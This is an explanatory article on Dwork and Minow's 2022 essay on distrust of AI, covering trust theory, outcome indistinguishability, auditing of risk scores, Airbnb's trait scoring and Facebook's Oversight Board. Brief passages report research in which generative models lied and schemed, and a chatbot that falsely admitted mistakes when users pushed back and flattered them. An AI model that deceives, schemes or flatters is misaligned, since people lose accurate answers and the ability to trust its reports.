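# "Distrust of Artificial Intelligence" (2022) by Cynthia Dwork and Martha Minow

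## The essay and its idea of trust

*Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Cynthia Dwork and Martha Minow, is an essay on why people distrust artificial intelligence (AI) and what computer science and law might do about it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences published it in "AI and Society", the spring 2022 issue of its journal *Daedalus* (volume 151, number 2, pages 309 to 321), edited by the technologist James Manyika. Dwork is a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on privacy-preserving data analysis and fairness in algorithms. Minow is a Harvard law professor whose books cover subjects that include school desegregation, forgiveness in law and the decline of the news media. The issue also contains two essays on related legal topics, one by Sonia Katyal on democracy and distrust and one by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq on regulation.

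### What the essay covers

Dwork and Minow use the word "AI" in two senses. Early on they borrow a broad description from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which covers any tool that can perceive, plan, communicate or act, often without human oversight. When they turn to distrust, they narrow this to techniques that find patterns in past data and extend them to new cases. The resulting program is a "learned algorithm". It may classify (is this tumour benign?) or predict (how likely is this student to graduate within four years?), and governments and companies use such programs to hand out benefits and burdens. The essay appeared some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it does not discuss chatbots. The typical system it considers gives a person a score.

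Much of the distrust Dwork and Minow describe starts with data. Records are incomplete or wrong, and the errors tend to reflect existing racial and gender divisions. Designers often cannot observe the event they care about, so they use a recorded event as a proxy, such as re-arrest for reoffending or a call to child protective services for danger to a child. Agencies also use tools for purposes they weren't designed for. Dwork and Minow mention software meant to identify detainees who would need extra support after release, which was then used to decide whether to release them. Even with good data, nobody can check a prediction about one person's future when it is made, and Dwork and Minow doubt that the probability of an unrepeatable event has a clear meaning.

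Distrust also comes from the relation between the people who run a system and the people it affects. Companies such as Facebook and Airbnb have interests that diverge from those of their users, and users lose control over what others know about them. People who have experienced discrimination or exploitation are suspicious of AI as a result. AI also mostly lacks the usual ways of building trust in a court or a hospital, such as letting outsiders see how it works or giving those affected a say. Some people object that no human visibly takes part in the decision. Many also fear for their jobs. Dwork and Minow cite a British survey in which more than 60 per cent of respondents worried that AI would replace them at work, and an American one in which 37 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 had the same fear. This fear is a little different from the rest because a person can have it while believing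 that the technology works well.

Dwork and Minow present their remedies in the last two pages. People who build and deploy AI should involve a wider range of those affected in choosing its uses, its data and the criteria for judging it. The greater the risk of error and bias, the more they should invest in recourse, meaning ways for a person to contest a decision and have an error corrected. Regulation, outside monitors and industry standards should push firms to compete for trust. Dwork and Minow don't define fairness or propose a particular statute. They also don't mention differential privacy, which Dwork helped to invent. It guarantees that the result of an analysis hardly depends on whether any one person's data went into it. Most of the technical work appears only in the endnotes. Their argument about what has gone wrong between AI and the public is broad, and much of it depends on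 what they mean by trust.

### Two definitions of trust

Dwork and Minow begin with the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines trust as belief in the reliability or truth of a person or thing. A few paragraphs later they quote the political theorist Russell Hardin, who explained trust as "encapsulated interest". In his account, I trust you because I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously, in particular because you want our relationship to continue. Hardin sums up the idea on the first page of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) as "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests" (quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). A shopkeeper who wants my business next week has a motive not to cheat me today, which is enough for trust even without kindness.

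Dwork and Minow illustrate both definitions with a child whom a parent sends out to buy milk. The child may forget the milk, which is unreliable in the dictionary's sense, or may buy it and keep the change. A child who keeps the change has done the errand but served their own interests instead of the parent's, and a parent who checked only for the milk would not notice. A written list helps prevent forgetting, whereas a receipt helps the parent check the change. Dwork and Minow treat both cases as evidence of unreliability, which blurs a difference that matters a great deal for AI.

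Suppose a lender uses a learned algorithm to estimate the highest interest rate each applicant will accept, and the estimates are nearly always right. By the dictionary definition, applicants who know this have good reason to trust the program. By Hardin's definition they have none, because the lender uses that accuracy to take more of their money, and a more accurate program would make them worse off. Conversely, a charity whose staff care only about the families they help might rank those families with a program that is wrong a third of the time. The families would then have reason to trust the charity's motives but would be foolish to trust its ranking.

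The software for detainees shows how a system meant to help people can later be used against them. Even if its scores stayed just as accurate after its use changed, a detainee who had answered questions frankly to get help would find that the same answers now counted against release. Dwork and Minow need the dictionary's definition of trust for their complaints about data and proxies, and Hardin's for their complaints about companies. A person has good reason to trust an AI system only when it satisfies both definitions, and the essay would be clearer if it had said so.

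### Software and the people behind it

Hardin's definition does not fit software well. Dwork and Minow write that learned algorithms show no sign of adhering to the interests of the people they affect, and they count this "apparent indifference" among the causes of distrust. But a program that scores loan applicants has no interests of its own, so it cannot encapsulate anyone else's. A thermometer is just as indifferent, and nobody distrusts it for that reason. In *Finding Trust in Government* (2018), the philosopher Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. We can trust a car to start or the ice to hold our weight, but this only means predicting that it will. The fuller kind, which someone can betray, is trust in a person.

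Talk of trusting an algorithm is naturally read as shorthand for trusting the people and institutions behind it, and Dwork and Minow mostly write as if they accept this. When they apply Hardin's phrase to a case, they worry that Airbnb, the company, refuses to encapsulate the interests of those affected. Their warning that AI may serve only governments and companies is also about who directs its designers.

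This seems right, but it leaves open which people one is supposed to trust. A family that loses a benefit may deal with a caseworker who follows a score from a computer program. The agency may have bought that program from a vendor whose engineers trained it on records from another office. Each of these people may wish the family well or may not know it exists, so Hardin's test gives no single answer for the whole chain.

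It is also less obvious than it was in 2022 that software has nothing like an interest. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, cites research in which generative AI models, which produce text and images, lied and schemed. It is sensible to ask what such a model is trying to achieve, even without assuming it has feelings, whereas nobody had reason to ask that about a program that estimates the chance of re-arrest.

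### Hardin's doubts about government

Borrowing from Hardin raises a more serious difficulty. In the same 2002 book, he concluded that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies, a line that Faulkner quotes in order to dispute it. The conclusion follows fairly directly from Hardin's definition. To trust an official in his sense, I need grounds for thinking that the official has an interest in looking after my interests, and as one citizen among millions I know next to nothing about that. Usually we also have no relationship that the official would be sorry to lose. The same holds for one user of a platform with billions of accounts, and for a defendant whose risk score comes from a company's software. Dwork and Minow do not mention Hardin's conclusion, but if he was right, much of the trust they hope to build cannot exist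 under the definition they chose.

Hardin (2013), in *Government without trust*, suggested that falling trust in government may not be a symptom of a major problem, because the state has a smaller role in a globalised economy and people have less need to trust it. That argument is hard to apply to AI, which is taking on more decisions about people's lives.

Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, granted that trust in government may be overrated but thought Hardin overstated his case in calling it impossible or unnecessary. Faulkner thinks Hardin described only one kind of trust, which Faulkner calls predictive, where I rely on you to do something because I believe you will do it. But I can also rely on you because I think you ought to do it. If we have agreed to meet in a café, I wait there on the understanding that you know I am waiting and will treat this as a reason to come.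 I haven't calculated your interests, and if you stay away I will feel let down as well as mistaken. On Faulkner's view, we can trust a government even though we cannot calculate its representatives' interests.

When Dwork and Minow turn from persons to institutions, they set aside encapsulated interest for a while and say that people who rely on the law have reasons to believe that it follows governing norms and practices. Their model is the hospital, where patients cannot inspect a surgeon's motives but can know that an expert board has accredited the hospital, that regulators forbid doctors to profit from the number of patients they refer, and that the hospital has some way of responding to its mistakes. Rules like the one on referrals partly fill the role that Hardin assigned to the relationship, because they remove a reason for the doctor to act against the patient.

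This is probably the best answer to Hardin's doubts, though it makes the patient's trust in the hospital depend on trust in the accreditors and regulators. Dwork and Minow concede that outside review does nothing for trust if people distrust the reviewers. They add that disclosure can feed misunderstanding when people are already distrustful. Faulkner reports a related worry from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that measures meant to restore trust through transparency often undermine it. The hospital model shows that people can trust a large institution without knowing anyone's motives, but it doesn't explain how to build that trust when they already distrust everyone who might vouch for the institution.

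### Warranted trust

In their abstract, Dwork and Minow present their proposals as steps to increase trust in AI systems. That goal is questionable as it stands. The lender described above would welcome more trust from its borrowers, and a company can raise trust by advertising or by giving its product a friendly voice, without otherwise changing the product. The better aim is warranted trust (not Dwork and Minow's phrase), meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the other party is, including little trust in a system that deserves little.

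Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023), make this point on behalf of people whom social institutions have treated badly. They call distrust of AI "warranted and healthy" when the AI contributes to their marginalisation, and they warn against assuming that more trust should be the goal. Part of their argument is that trusting makes a person vulnerable, which is less risky for people with money and security.

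In an invented example, a program decides claims correctly 80 per cent of the time. For a person with savings, a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so relying on the program yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. For a person whom a wrong decision would make homeless, a right decision is still worth 1 but a wrong one might be worth −9, so the average is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Both people know the same facts about the program, but only the first has good reason to rely on it.

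Knowles and colleagues conclude from such considerations that trustworthiness may be partly subjective. One could also say that the error rate is a fact and the stakes differ from person to person. Either way, an auditor cannot settle whether trust is warranted by giving a system a single grade, because the answer depends on who is being asked to trust it.

On a generous reading, Dwork and Minow hope for more trust because they hope for better systems. Their closing sentence is "Trust must be earned", and their proposed remedies would, if they worked, make systems more deserving of trust, since audits can find faults and recourse can repair them. They also accept that discrimination gives people reasons for suspicion.

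Dwork and Minow never quite settle their view of distrust. "Distrust is corrosive," they write near the beginning, after explaining that doubt causes anxiety and undermines the cooperation on which public and private action depends. A page later they remark that distrust, and the vigilance it inspires, may protect people against exploitation. These statements can both be true if the first is about a general suspicion of everybody, which makes ordinary dealings harder, and the second is about suspicion with good grounds, such as that of a company that has cheated its customers. Dwork and Minow do not draw this distinction, but their remarks on X-rays suggest it. People distrusted X-rays and demanded regulation, and wide trust followed once there were professional training and standards that took account of health. Distrust was useful in that case, because there would have been less pressure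 for the standards if someone had reassured the public beforehand.

### Too much trust

By 2026 Minow was worrying about people who defer to AI too readily. In a *McGill Law Journal* article developed from lectures she gave in Toronto and Montreal in October 2025, she compares generative AI with authoritarian government. She argues that both make people passive and wear down their capacity to think and judge for themselves.

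Some of Minow's evidence comes from careful studies. In an experiment on screening early-stage innovations, people with AI assistance were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. In a survey, knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Because this is a correlation between self-reports, it doesn't establish that confidence reduced critical thinking. Her other evidence is weaker. She draws on news stories, classroom anecdotes and a comic video of a man who cannot manage a purchase without consulting his chatbot. She also reports that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrongly admitted to a mistake 98 per cent of the time when users challenged it, but the figure comes from a 2024 conference paper on models that Anthropic has long since replaced.

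Minow does not say that her view has changed, and she still holds that AI reflects and amplifies social distrust. She does not mention the 2022 essay, although she cites Katyal's companion piece from the same issue. Several of her proposals would have fit in the earlier essay. For example, she wants community members to have an easy way to raise concerns when a government proposes to adopt an AI tool, and she wants the role of AI in decisions to be clear.

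The larger difference is in the technology. Dwork and Minow thought that learned algorithms aroused distrust partly because they seemed indifferent to the people they affected. A chatbot seems to care about its users because it flatters them and agrees with them, and Minow argues that companies cultivate dependency to keep people using and paying for the product. In Hardin's terms, the user sees apparent signs of encapsulated interest, but these are poor evidence about the company's interests. Simply calling for more trust does not address this problem. The idea of warranted trust applies both to chatbots that flatter and to scores that seem indifferent, which is a good reason to prefer it.

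### What surveys show

Public distrust of AI now coexists with heavy use. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, while 66 per cent used AI regularly. About 70 per cent thought regulation was necessary. Respondents had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety and ethical soundness.

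The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. These results support Dwork and Minow on the fear of job loss and on the suspicion that companies serve themselves. They do not address the more technical worry about predictions that nobody can check. A general poll is unlikely to detect that worry, because a person can have a score for years without wondering what it would mean for the score to be correct.

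## Predictions about individuals without ground truth

Dwork and Minow think people cannot check a learned algorithm's score against the facts because "there is no ground truth available", ground truth being those facts. Their argument treats three complaints as one. The outcome may lie in the future, the recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters, and the probability of an event that can happen only once may have no clear meaning. These complaints apply to different systems and have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately.

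### Facts that arrive late

The tumour in the essay has a ground truth, because it is already benign or malignant when a program classifies it, and a pathologist can usually find out which from a biopsy. A hospital can therefore run the program on a thousand tumours that pathologists have already examined and count the mistakes. Dwork and Minow point out that this proves nothing about the next patient, who was not in the training data. The same is true of a blood test, and doctors rely on blood tests with known error rates. The practical difficulty is that doctors may biopsy only the tumours that the program flags as suspicious, and then nobody counts the cancers it missed.

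When a program predicts whether a student will graduate in four years, the outcome is not yet settled, but the college can learn it by waiting. The delay means that the program can only be tested on earlier students, and one that did well on students who enrolled in 2018 may do worse on those who enrol in 2026. People also act on predictions, which can change the outcome. If a college gives extra tutoring to a student with a low score and the student then graduates, a reasonable warning will look like an error. In criminal justice, acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high score, nobody will see what the defendant would have done outside.

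### Proxies

Waiting does not help when the record is of the wrong thing, as when re-arrest stands in for reoffending.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the people in each of two groups reoffend within two years. The police catch half of the offenders in the first group and a third of those in the second, perhaps because they patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, and they never arrest an innocent person. The re-arrest rates are then 15 per cent and 10 per cent. A program that learns from these records and predicts re-arrest perfectly will give the groups average scores of 0.15 and 0.10. A judge who reads the scores as risks of reoffending will think the first group is 50 per cent more dangerous than the second, although the two are equally dangerous and both scores are far too low.

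More arrest records would only make the program's estimates of 15 and 10 more precise. To recover the figure of 30, one has to divide each rate by the share of offenders whom the police catch. Arrest records cannot show that share because they leave out offenders who were not caught. That information would have to come from another source, such as confidential surveys that ask people what offences they have committed.

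Proxies are a much smaller problem when a college predicts graduation, because its record of who graduated is very nearly what it wants to predict. They are a serious fault in some systems and a minor one in others, and a designer can often choose a better proxy.

### Events that happen once

Even with perfect records and unlimited time to wait for outcomes, it is unclear what an individual's score means. Suppose a program gives a student a 0.7 chance of graduating. Whether she graduates or drops out, the outcome doesn't show whether 0.7 was right. Dwork and Minow wonder whether apparent randomness would disappear if we had enough information and computing power. In an endnote, they cite the statistician Philip Dawid, who reviewed many philosophical accounts of individual risk and concluded that the idea remains elusive, and a technical paper that Dwork co-wrote.

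In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues consider two ways to interpret an individual probability. One is to count similar people. If a program knows only a student's grades and test scores, 0.7 can mean that 70 per cent of students with those grades and scores graduate. This stops working when the program knows so much about each student, down to their connections on social media, that no two are alike. The other way is to suppose that each person has a real chance of the outcome, which may be 0 or 1. This is coherent, but we see only one outcome per person, so we cannot recover the chances or even tell whether any lie strictly between 0 and 1.

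Checking scores against frequencies does not establish the right score for an individual case either. If a weather predictor is calibrated, it rains on 60 per cent of the days when it gives a 60 per cent chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that another calibrated predictor might give only 30 per cent for one of those days. Both can match the observed frequencies because they average over different sets of days.

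Dwork and Minow's conclusion that predictions from limited or faulty information create an illusion of truth is too strong if it means that the predictions are useless. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person who assigns a loss of 0.9 to getting wet and 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day. This person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10 per cent. If they have only a forecast to go on, applying this rule to it is still their best policy as long as the forecast is calibrated, even if a better forecast is possible. But the benefit is an average over many decisions, so a college that makes a thousand decisions a year can count on it in a way that a student with only one college career cannot.

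### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and colleagues propose asking whether anyone could tell predictions apart from the true probabilities, instead of whether the two are equal. They took the idea from cryptography, where a string of digits is random enough if no efficient program can distinguish it from coin flips.

To apply it, one uses the predictor to simulate outcomes. For a student with a score of 0.7, one flips a weighted coin that comes up "graduates" 70 per cent of the time. A test is a procedure that takes a student and an outcome, either real or simulated, and returns 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if every test in a chosen set returns 1 about equally often on real and on simulated outcomes:

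|Pr[A(i, o, p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ, p) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here A is the test, i is a person picked at random, o is the real outcome, õ is the simulated one, p is the predictor (which the test may have some access to), and ε is the tolerance. The condition must hold for every test in the set.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 students graduate and that a program scores all of them at 0.5. The program is perfectly calibrated, because half of the students it scores at 0.5 graduate. But among the 200 students who transferred from another college, 160 graduate. A test returns 1 if a randomly chosen student transferred and graduated, which happens with probability 160/1,000 = 0.16 on real outcomes. In the simulated outcomes, each student graduates with probability 0.5, so about 100 of the 200 transfer students graduate and the test returns 1 with probability 0.10. The difference of 0.06 exceeds a tolerance of 0.01,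 so the program fails.

The repair is to score the subgroup at 0.8 and everyone else at 340/800 = 0.425. The test then gives 0.16 in both cases. A transfer student's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 although nothing about the student has changed, which is a good reason not to treat either number as a fact about that student.

How demanding the standard is depends on what the tests may look at. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival, and they distinguish four levels of access:

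- With no access, the board sees each patient's file and an outcome, real or simulated.
- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
- With oracle access, it can also ask for the program's prediction about any other patient it likes.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

The test on transfer students needs no access to the predictions, and passing such tests means only that the average score in each group is about right. Tests that use the predictions can catch more errors. Suppose a program scores 100 transfer students at 0.9 and the other 100 at 0.7, but 70 of the first group graduate and 90 of the second. The average score still matches the overall graduation rate of 0.8. But a test that returns 1 for transfer students who scored 0.9 and graduated averages 0.07 on real outcomes and 0.09 on simulated ones, so the program fails.

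Dwork and colleagues prove that passing tests with sample access is essentially equivalent to multi-calibration, an older standard from research on fairness. Multi-calibration requires scores to match observed frequencies both overall and within each group in a specified collection. Any set of tests can be matched with a closely related collection of groups, and vice versa, so that meeting one standard guarantees meeting the other.

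They also show how to build a predictor that passes the tests. One starts with any predictor, finds a test it fails, adjusts the predictions to reduce the failure, and repeats. Each adjustment brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by at least a certain amount, so the process stops after at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds. At the sample-access level, the finished predictor is not much more complicated than the tests, however complicated the world is. With oracle access, it can be far larger. Each round may have to include a copy of the current predictor for every query a test makes, so a test that makes ten queries can increase the predictor's size tenfold in one round.

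### What a passing predictor can get wrong

After the repair, the program gives all 200 transfer students a score of 0.8. Forty of them will not graduate, but the scores don't identify which 40. A pattern that would identify them may exist, but if no test in the set can find it, the score of 0.8 passes. Dwork and colleagues say that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection would reveal. The files may also lack the information needed to separate the 40 from the rest. For example, a genome is enough to tell almost any two people apart, but not to determine whether either of them will repay a loan.

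The standard does not detect when the recorded outcome is a proxy, because o in the formula is whatever someone recorded. If the records show re-arrests, the scores of 0.15 for the heavily policed group and 0.10 for the other pass every test based on group membership. A predictor that gave everyone the true reoffending rate of 0.30 would fail. If the two groups are the same size, the test "in the heavily policed group and re-arrested" returns 1 with probability 0.075 on real outcomes and 0.15 on outcomes simulated from that predictor. An auditor who applied the standard mechanically would tell the designers to replace the accurate predictor with the biased one.

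Someone also has to choose the groups. Group fairness usually compares averages across a few of them. It might require a college to offer extra tutoring to the same share of men and women, and the college could comply by choosing the women carefully and the men at random. Individual fairness, which Dwork and four co-authors proposed in 2012, requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand receive similar treatment. This would forbid what the college did, but it needs a measure of similarity, which people will disagree about. As Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, multi-calibration and its relatives are meant to bridge the two approaches by covering many groups, which can overlap. A student who belongs to twenty of the groups has more protection than one who belongs to two, but still has no guarantee about their own case.

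The main results of Casacuberta and colleagues concern omnipredictors, which a vendor might promise instead. An omnipredictor does at least as well as every model in some comparison class, whichever of many loss functions is used to measure performance. Multi-calibration was known to produce omnipredictors, but Casacuberta and colleagues prove that an omnipredictor need not be fair to groups, or even get the overall average right.

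To apply their construction to the 1,000 students, suppose that 500 will graduate, but in a pattern that no model in the comparison class can detect, so those models can do no better than score everyone at 0.5. A predictor that scores the future graduates at 1 and everyone else at 0.5 outperforms them all, because its scores are closer to the truth for the graduates and the same for everyone else. But its average score is 0.75, so it forecasts 750 graduates when there will be 500. A buyer who learned only that the program outperformed its competitors on every measure would not know that it overestimates the number of graduates.

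They also show that a stricter standard, a version of outcome indistinguishability tailored to loss functions, rules this out. Under mild conditions, any predictor that meets it must satisfy a form of calibration and be roughly accurate on average in every group. So a regulator who cares about groups should require indistinguishability, not just good performance.

Even calibration is hard to measure. The most popular measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between each score and the observed frequency among people with that score. Suppose half of 1,000 students will graduate. A program that scores them all at 0.5 has an error of 0. If someone changes the scores to 0.501 for the students who will graduate and 0.499 for those who won't, the error jumps to 0.499, because everyone with a score of 0.501 graduates and no one with a score of 0.499 does. Such a small change in the scores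 should not change the error so much. Gopalan and Hu describe better measures but report that none yet has all the desired properties.

### Why auditors should be able to ask questions

Dwork and Minow cite *Outcome Indistinguishability* a second time, in an endnote on what "access" to an algorithm might mean. They don't mention that paper's most practical conclusion, that auditors of risk scores, such as those courts use, need at least oracle access and not just a file of past predictions.

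The argument depends on what an auditor can do with follow-up questions. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another, like a group of people who all know each other. Counting large cliques is slow, but someone who can already count smaller ones has a shortcut. For example, in a group of four people who all know each other, each person forms a trio with any pair of the other three, and there are 3 such pairs. Adding these up for all four people gives 12, but this counts every trio three times, once for each member, so there are 4 trios.

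In a hypothetical world, each person's file encodes a network, and the outcome depends on the number of cliques in it. An auditor can check directly that a predictor is right about the smallest cliques, then use those answers to check its answers about slightly larger ones, and so on. Each check is quick, but a predictor that passes them all must be able to count the largest cliques, which takes a very long time if clique counting is as slow as most researchers believed in 2020. A small, fast predictor could have passed if auditors saw only outcomes and past predictions. So querying the predictor lets an auditor catch faults that equally quick tests without queries would miss.

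The auditor's questions have to depend on the case. Dwork and colleagues show that if an auditor must submit every question before seeing the case, and may keep only a summary of the answers, a larger set of tests with sample access would do just as well. This suggests that a single batch of queries, agreed with the vendor in advance, would be a poor substitute for a live connection to the program.

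Dwork and Minow think that disclosing an algorithm has limited value because even experts can seldom understand the features it has learned. Auditing by asking questions also partly answers this doubt, since the auditor doesn't need to understand those features.

### The clique assumption after October 2026

The clique argument assumes that counting cliques of size k in a network of n points takes time at least n raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. Nobody has proved this. Among the reasons to think it plausible, Dwork and colleagues cited earlier work linking it to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many small logical constraints at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables. If a counting version of that hypothesis is true, clique counting must be slow.

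In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the same algorithms refute the counting version. This removes a reason to believe that clique counting is slow, but it does not show that it is fast. Dwork and colleagues assumed directly that clique counting is slow, so their proof is still valid.

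Dwork and colleagues also mentioned a supporting conjecture about finding k numbers in a list that add up to zero. Its simplest case, with three numbers, is false according to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026). Their sharpest bound used a conjecture that the best clique algorithms of the time could not be improved. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space*, report that Vassilevska Williams and Zamir have refuted it with a faster algorithm for large cliques, so that bound has lost its basis. The main result requires only that the power of n grow in proportion to k, and it still does in the new algorithm.

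A hypothesis about the k × k Clique problem might replace the lost support. The problem is to decide whether a network laid out as a square grid has a clique with one point from each row. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that the new algorithms for 3-SAT are not known to speed this problem up in general, and that Szeider has proposed treating its difficulty as a separate hypothesis. If extended to algorithms that use randomness, that hypothesis would imply that finding cliques of size k, and therefore counting them, is about as slow as Dwork and colleagues need.

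Their other hardness result relies on the assumption that BPP differs from PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error, and PSPACE is the class that it can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The refutation doesn't affect this assumption, because the new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far from quick. But the result is less relevant to real audits, because it concerns outcomes that no known quick procedure could generate and a tolerance that shrinks as the files grow longer.

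Whether a student graduates does not depend on counting cliques, and a legislature can let auditors query a program without waiting for complexity theorists. An auditor who can change only a defendant's postcode and see whether the score changes will learn something that a file of old scores may not contain. The unproved assumptions matter only for the stronger claim that, in some cases, no equally fast analysis of the old scores could make up for being unable to query the program.

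## Divergent interests and the loss of privacy

Dwork and Minow think distrust is reasonable when a system's owner profits at the expense of the people the system affects. Their two main examples are Airbnb and Facebook.

### Airbnb's trait analyzer

Airbnb bought a background-check company called Trooly and with it a patent for scoring people's trustworthiness. *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person* (Baveja, Dalvi and Das Sarma, 2015) describes the method, which is to collect documents about a person from sources such as blogs, social networks and commercial databases, and use them to measure behaviour and personality traits, including goodness, openness, narcissism and psychopathy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, adds that the score can depend on the scores of a person's associates, so a guest might be marked down because their friends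 have low scores.

Dwork and Minow report Airbnb's assurance that it was not deploying the software, but they think the purchase alone raises concerns that the company disregards the interests of those affected. The assurance was narrower than they suggest. In *Can A.I detect "narcissism, Machiavellianism, or psychopathy"?*, Benson reports that Airbnb said it was not "currently implementing all of the software's screening methods", so it may have been using some of them. Its spokesperson also said that the company does not necessarily use what it patents.

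In 2020 EPIC filed a complaint, *In re Airbnb*, with the US Federal Trade Commission, alleging that the company used the patented scoring. Airbnb has said openly that it scores every reservation for risk. In August 2022 it announced "anti-party technology" that could block a booking based on factors such as the guest's reviews, the length of the trip and the distance to the listing. In its *Supplemental Letter*, EPIC argues that this technology appears closely related to the Trooly system, but the factors Airbnb disclosed concern bookings more than personality. There is only weak evidence that Airbnb's scoring of guests includes psychopathy.

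The conflict of interest is also less simple than the essay implies. Hosts want Airbnb to keep out guests who might wreck their homes, and the company had reason to screen people after a shooting at a party in one of its rentals killed five. The harmless guests whom the program rejects are the ones with a grievance. Airbnb loses one fee by turning away a harmless guest and may lose far more by admitting a dangerous one, so it has a motive to reject too many people. The guest rejected by mistake suffers most of the harm and may never learn why it happened.

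### Facebook and engagement

Facebook makes most of its money from advertising. Whether or not a user clicks on a link, the company learns something that helps it choose what to show next and helps advertisers choose an audience. It therefore gains from the time people spend on the site, even if they later regret it. Dwork and Minow cite Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook vice president, who claimed that the site is addictive by design, and Sean Parker, an early investor, who said that it exploits weaknesses in people's neurochemistry. Both men knew the company well, but their remarks are not measurements of addiction.

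Hateful posts create a sharper conflict, because angry replies count as engagement just as approving ones do. Dwork and Minow argue that Facebook has a financial reason to keep such posts. They note that Facebook advises users to hide a post or unfollow its author before it suggests reporting the post.

Dwork and Minow write that the dangers of manipulation "came to fruition" in the 2020 US presidential election. They say that some conventional media repeated falsehoods, but that social media started and amplified them, leading to a widespread false belief that Donald Trump had won the popular vote. Their endnote cites news reports about Trump's false claims. These reports show that the claims spread, but not how much of the belief came from Facebook's choice of posts and how much from a sitting president repeating the claims on every channel.

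The companies usually answer that users can leave. Dwork and Minow reply that people cannot weigh risks they do not know about, and that many feel forced to use Facebook or LinkedIn anyway. They support this with a Pew Research Center survey, but misreport one finding slightly. Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, asked 963 American users to open the page where Facebook listed their interests for advertisers. Dwork and Minow are right that about half (51 per cent) were uncomfortable with the list. They also say that 74 per cent did not know how to find it, but Pew found that 74 per cent did not know it existed, and described the page as relatively easy to find. The correct finding supports the essay's argument better, since people seldom look for a setting they have never heard of.

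Better targeting would remove only part of people's discomfort with it. Companies can also say that targeting gives people what they want, and 59 per cent of Pew's respondents thought their list reflected their interests. But 48 per cent of those who found their list accurate were still uncomfortable with it, compared with 78 per cent of those who found it inaccurate.

### The Oversight Board

In 2018, Facebook announced an Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Dwork and Minow briefly dismiss the board, writing that it considers a tiny fraction of removals, that Facebook decides which cases it hears, and that it has done little about hatred because its task is to promote free speech.

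Their sources for this were out of date when the essay appeared. They cite a law review article from May 2020 and a *New Yorker* article from 12 October 2020. According to the Oversight Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and began issuing decisions in January 2021. Users can appeal to it directly, and it chooses which cases to hear. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees.

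The complaint about scale is still fair. eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work* quotes Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who thinks moderation has got worse since the Board began and that effective oversight would need to be much bigger and faster.

Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but may ignore its broader recommendations. According to the five-year review, Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. That figure seems too high, because the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave almost the same figure, 74 per cent of 317, but also counted work in progress and work Meta said it already did.

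The Oversight Board does criticise Meta in public. In October 2026 it objected that Meta had removed the "No Kings" protest account from Instagram before the US midterm elections and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva (Oversight Board, 2026). It added that Meta still publishes no measure of how well its election enforcement works, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. In both cases Meta blocked political speech that would have attracted plenty of attention, so poor automated enforcement is a likelier cause of the errors than the pursuit of engagement.

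The Oversight Board's future depends on funding from Meta, the company it judges. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's budget and might stop paying for it after 2028. In May, Reuters reported that Meta had added $13 million to secure the Board's work through 2028. Meta pays into a trust and cannot take the money back, which protects the Board when it rules against the company, but Meta has no obligation to add more.

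### Advertising from chatbot conversations

Meta now has a similar conflict with the users of its chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had announced it would use conversations with Meta AI to select people's advertisements and recommendations from 16 December 2025, and that people could opt out only by not using the chatbot. Proton, which sells privacy software, lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as exceptions.

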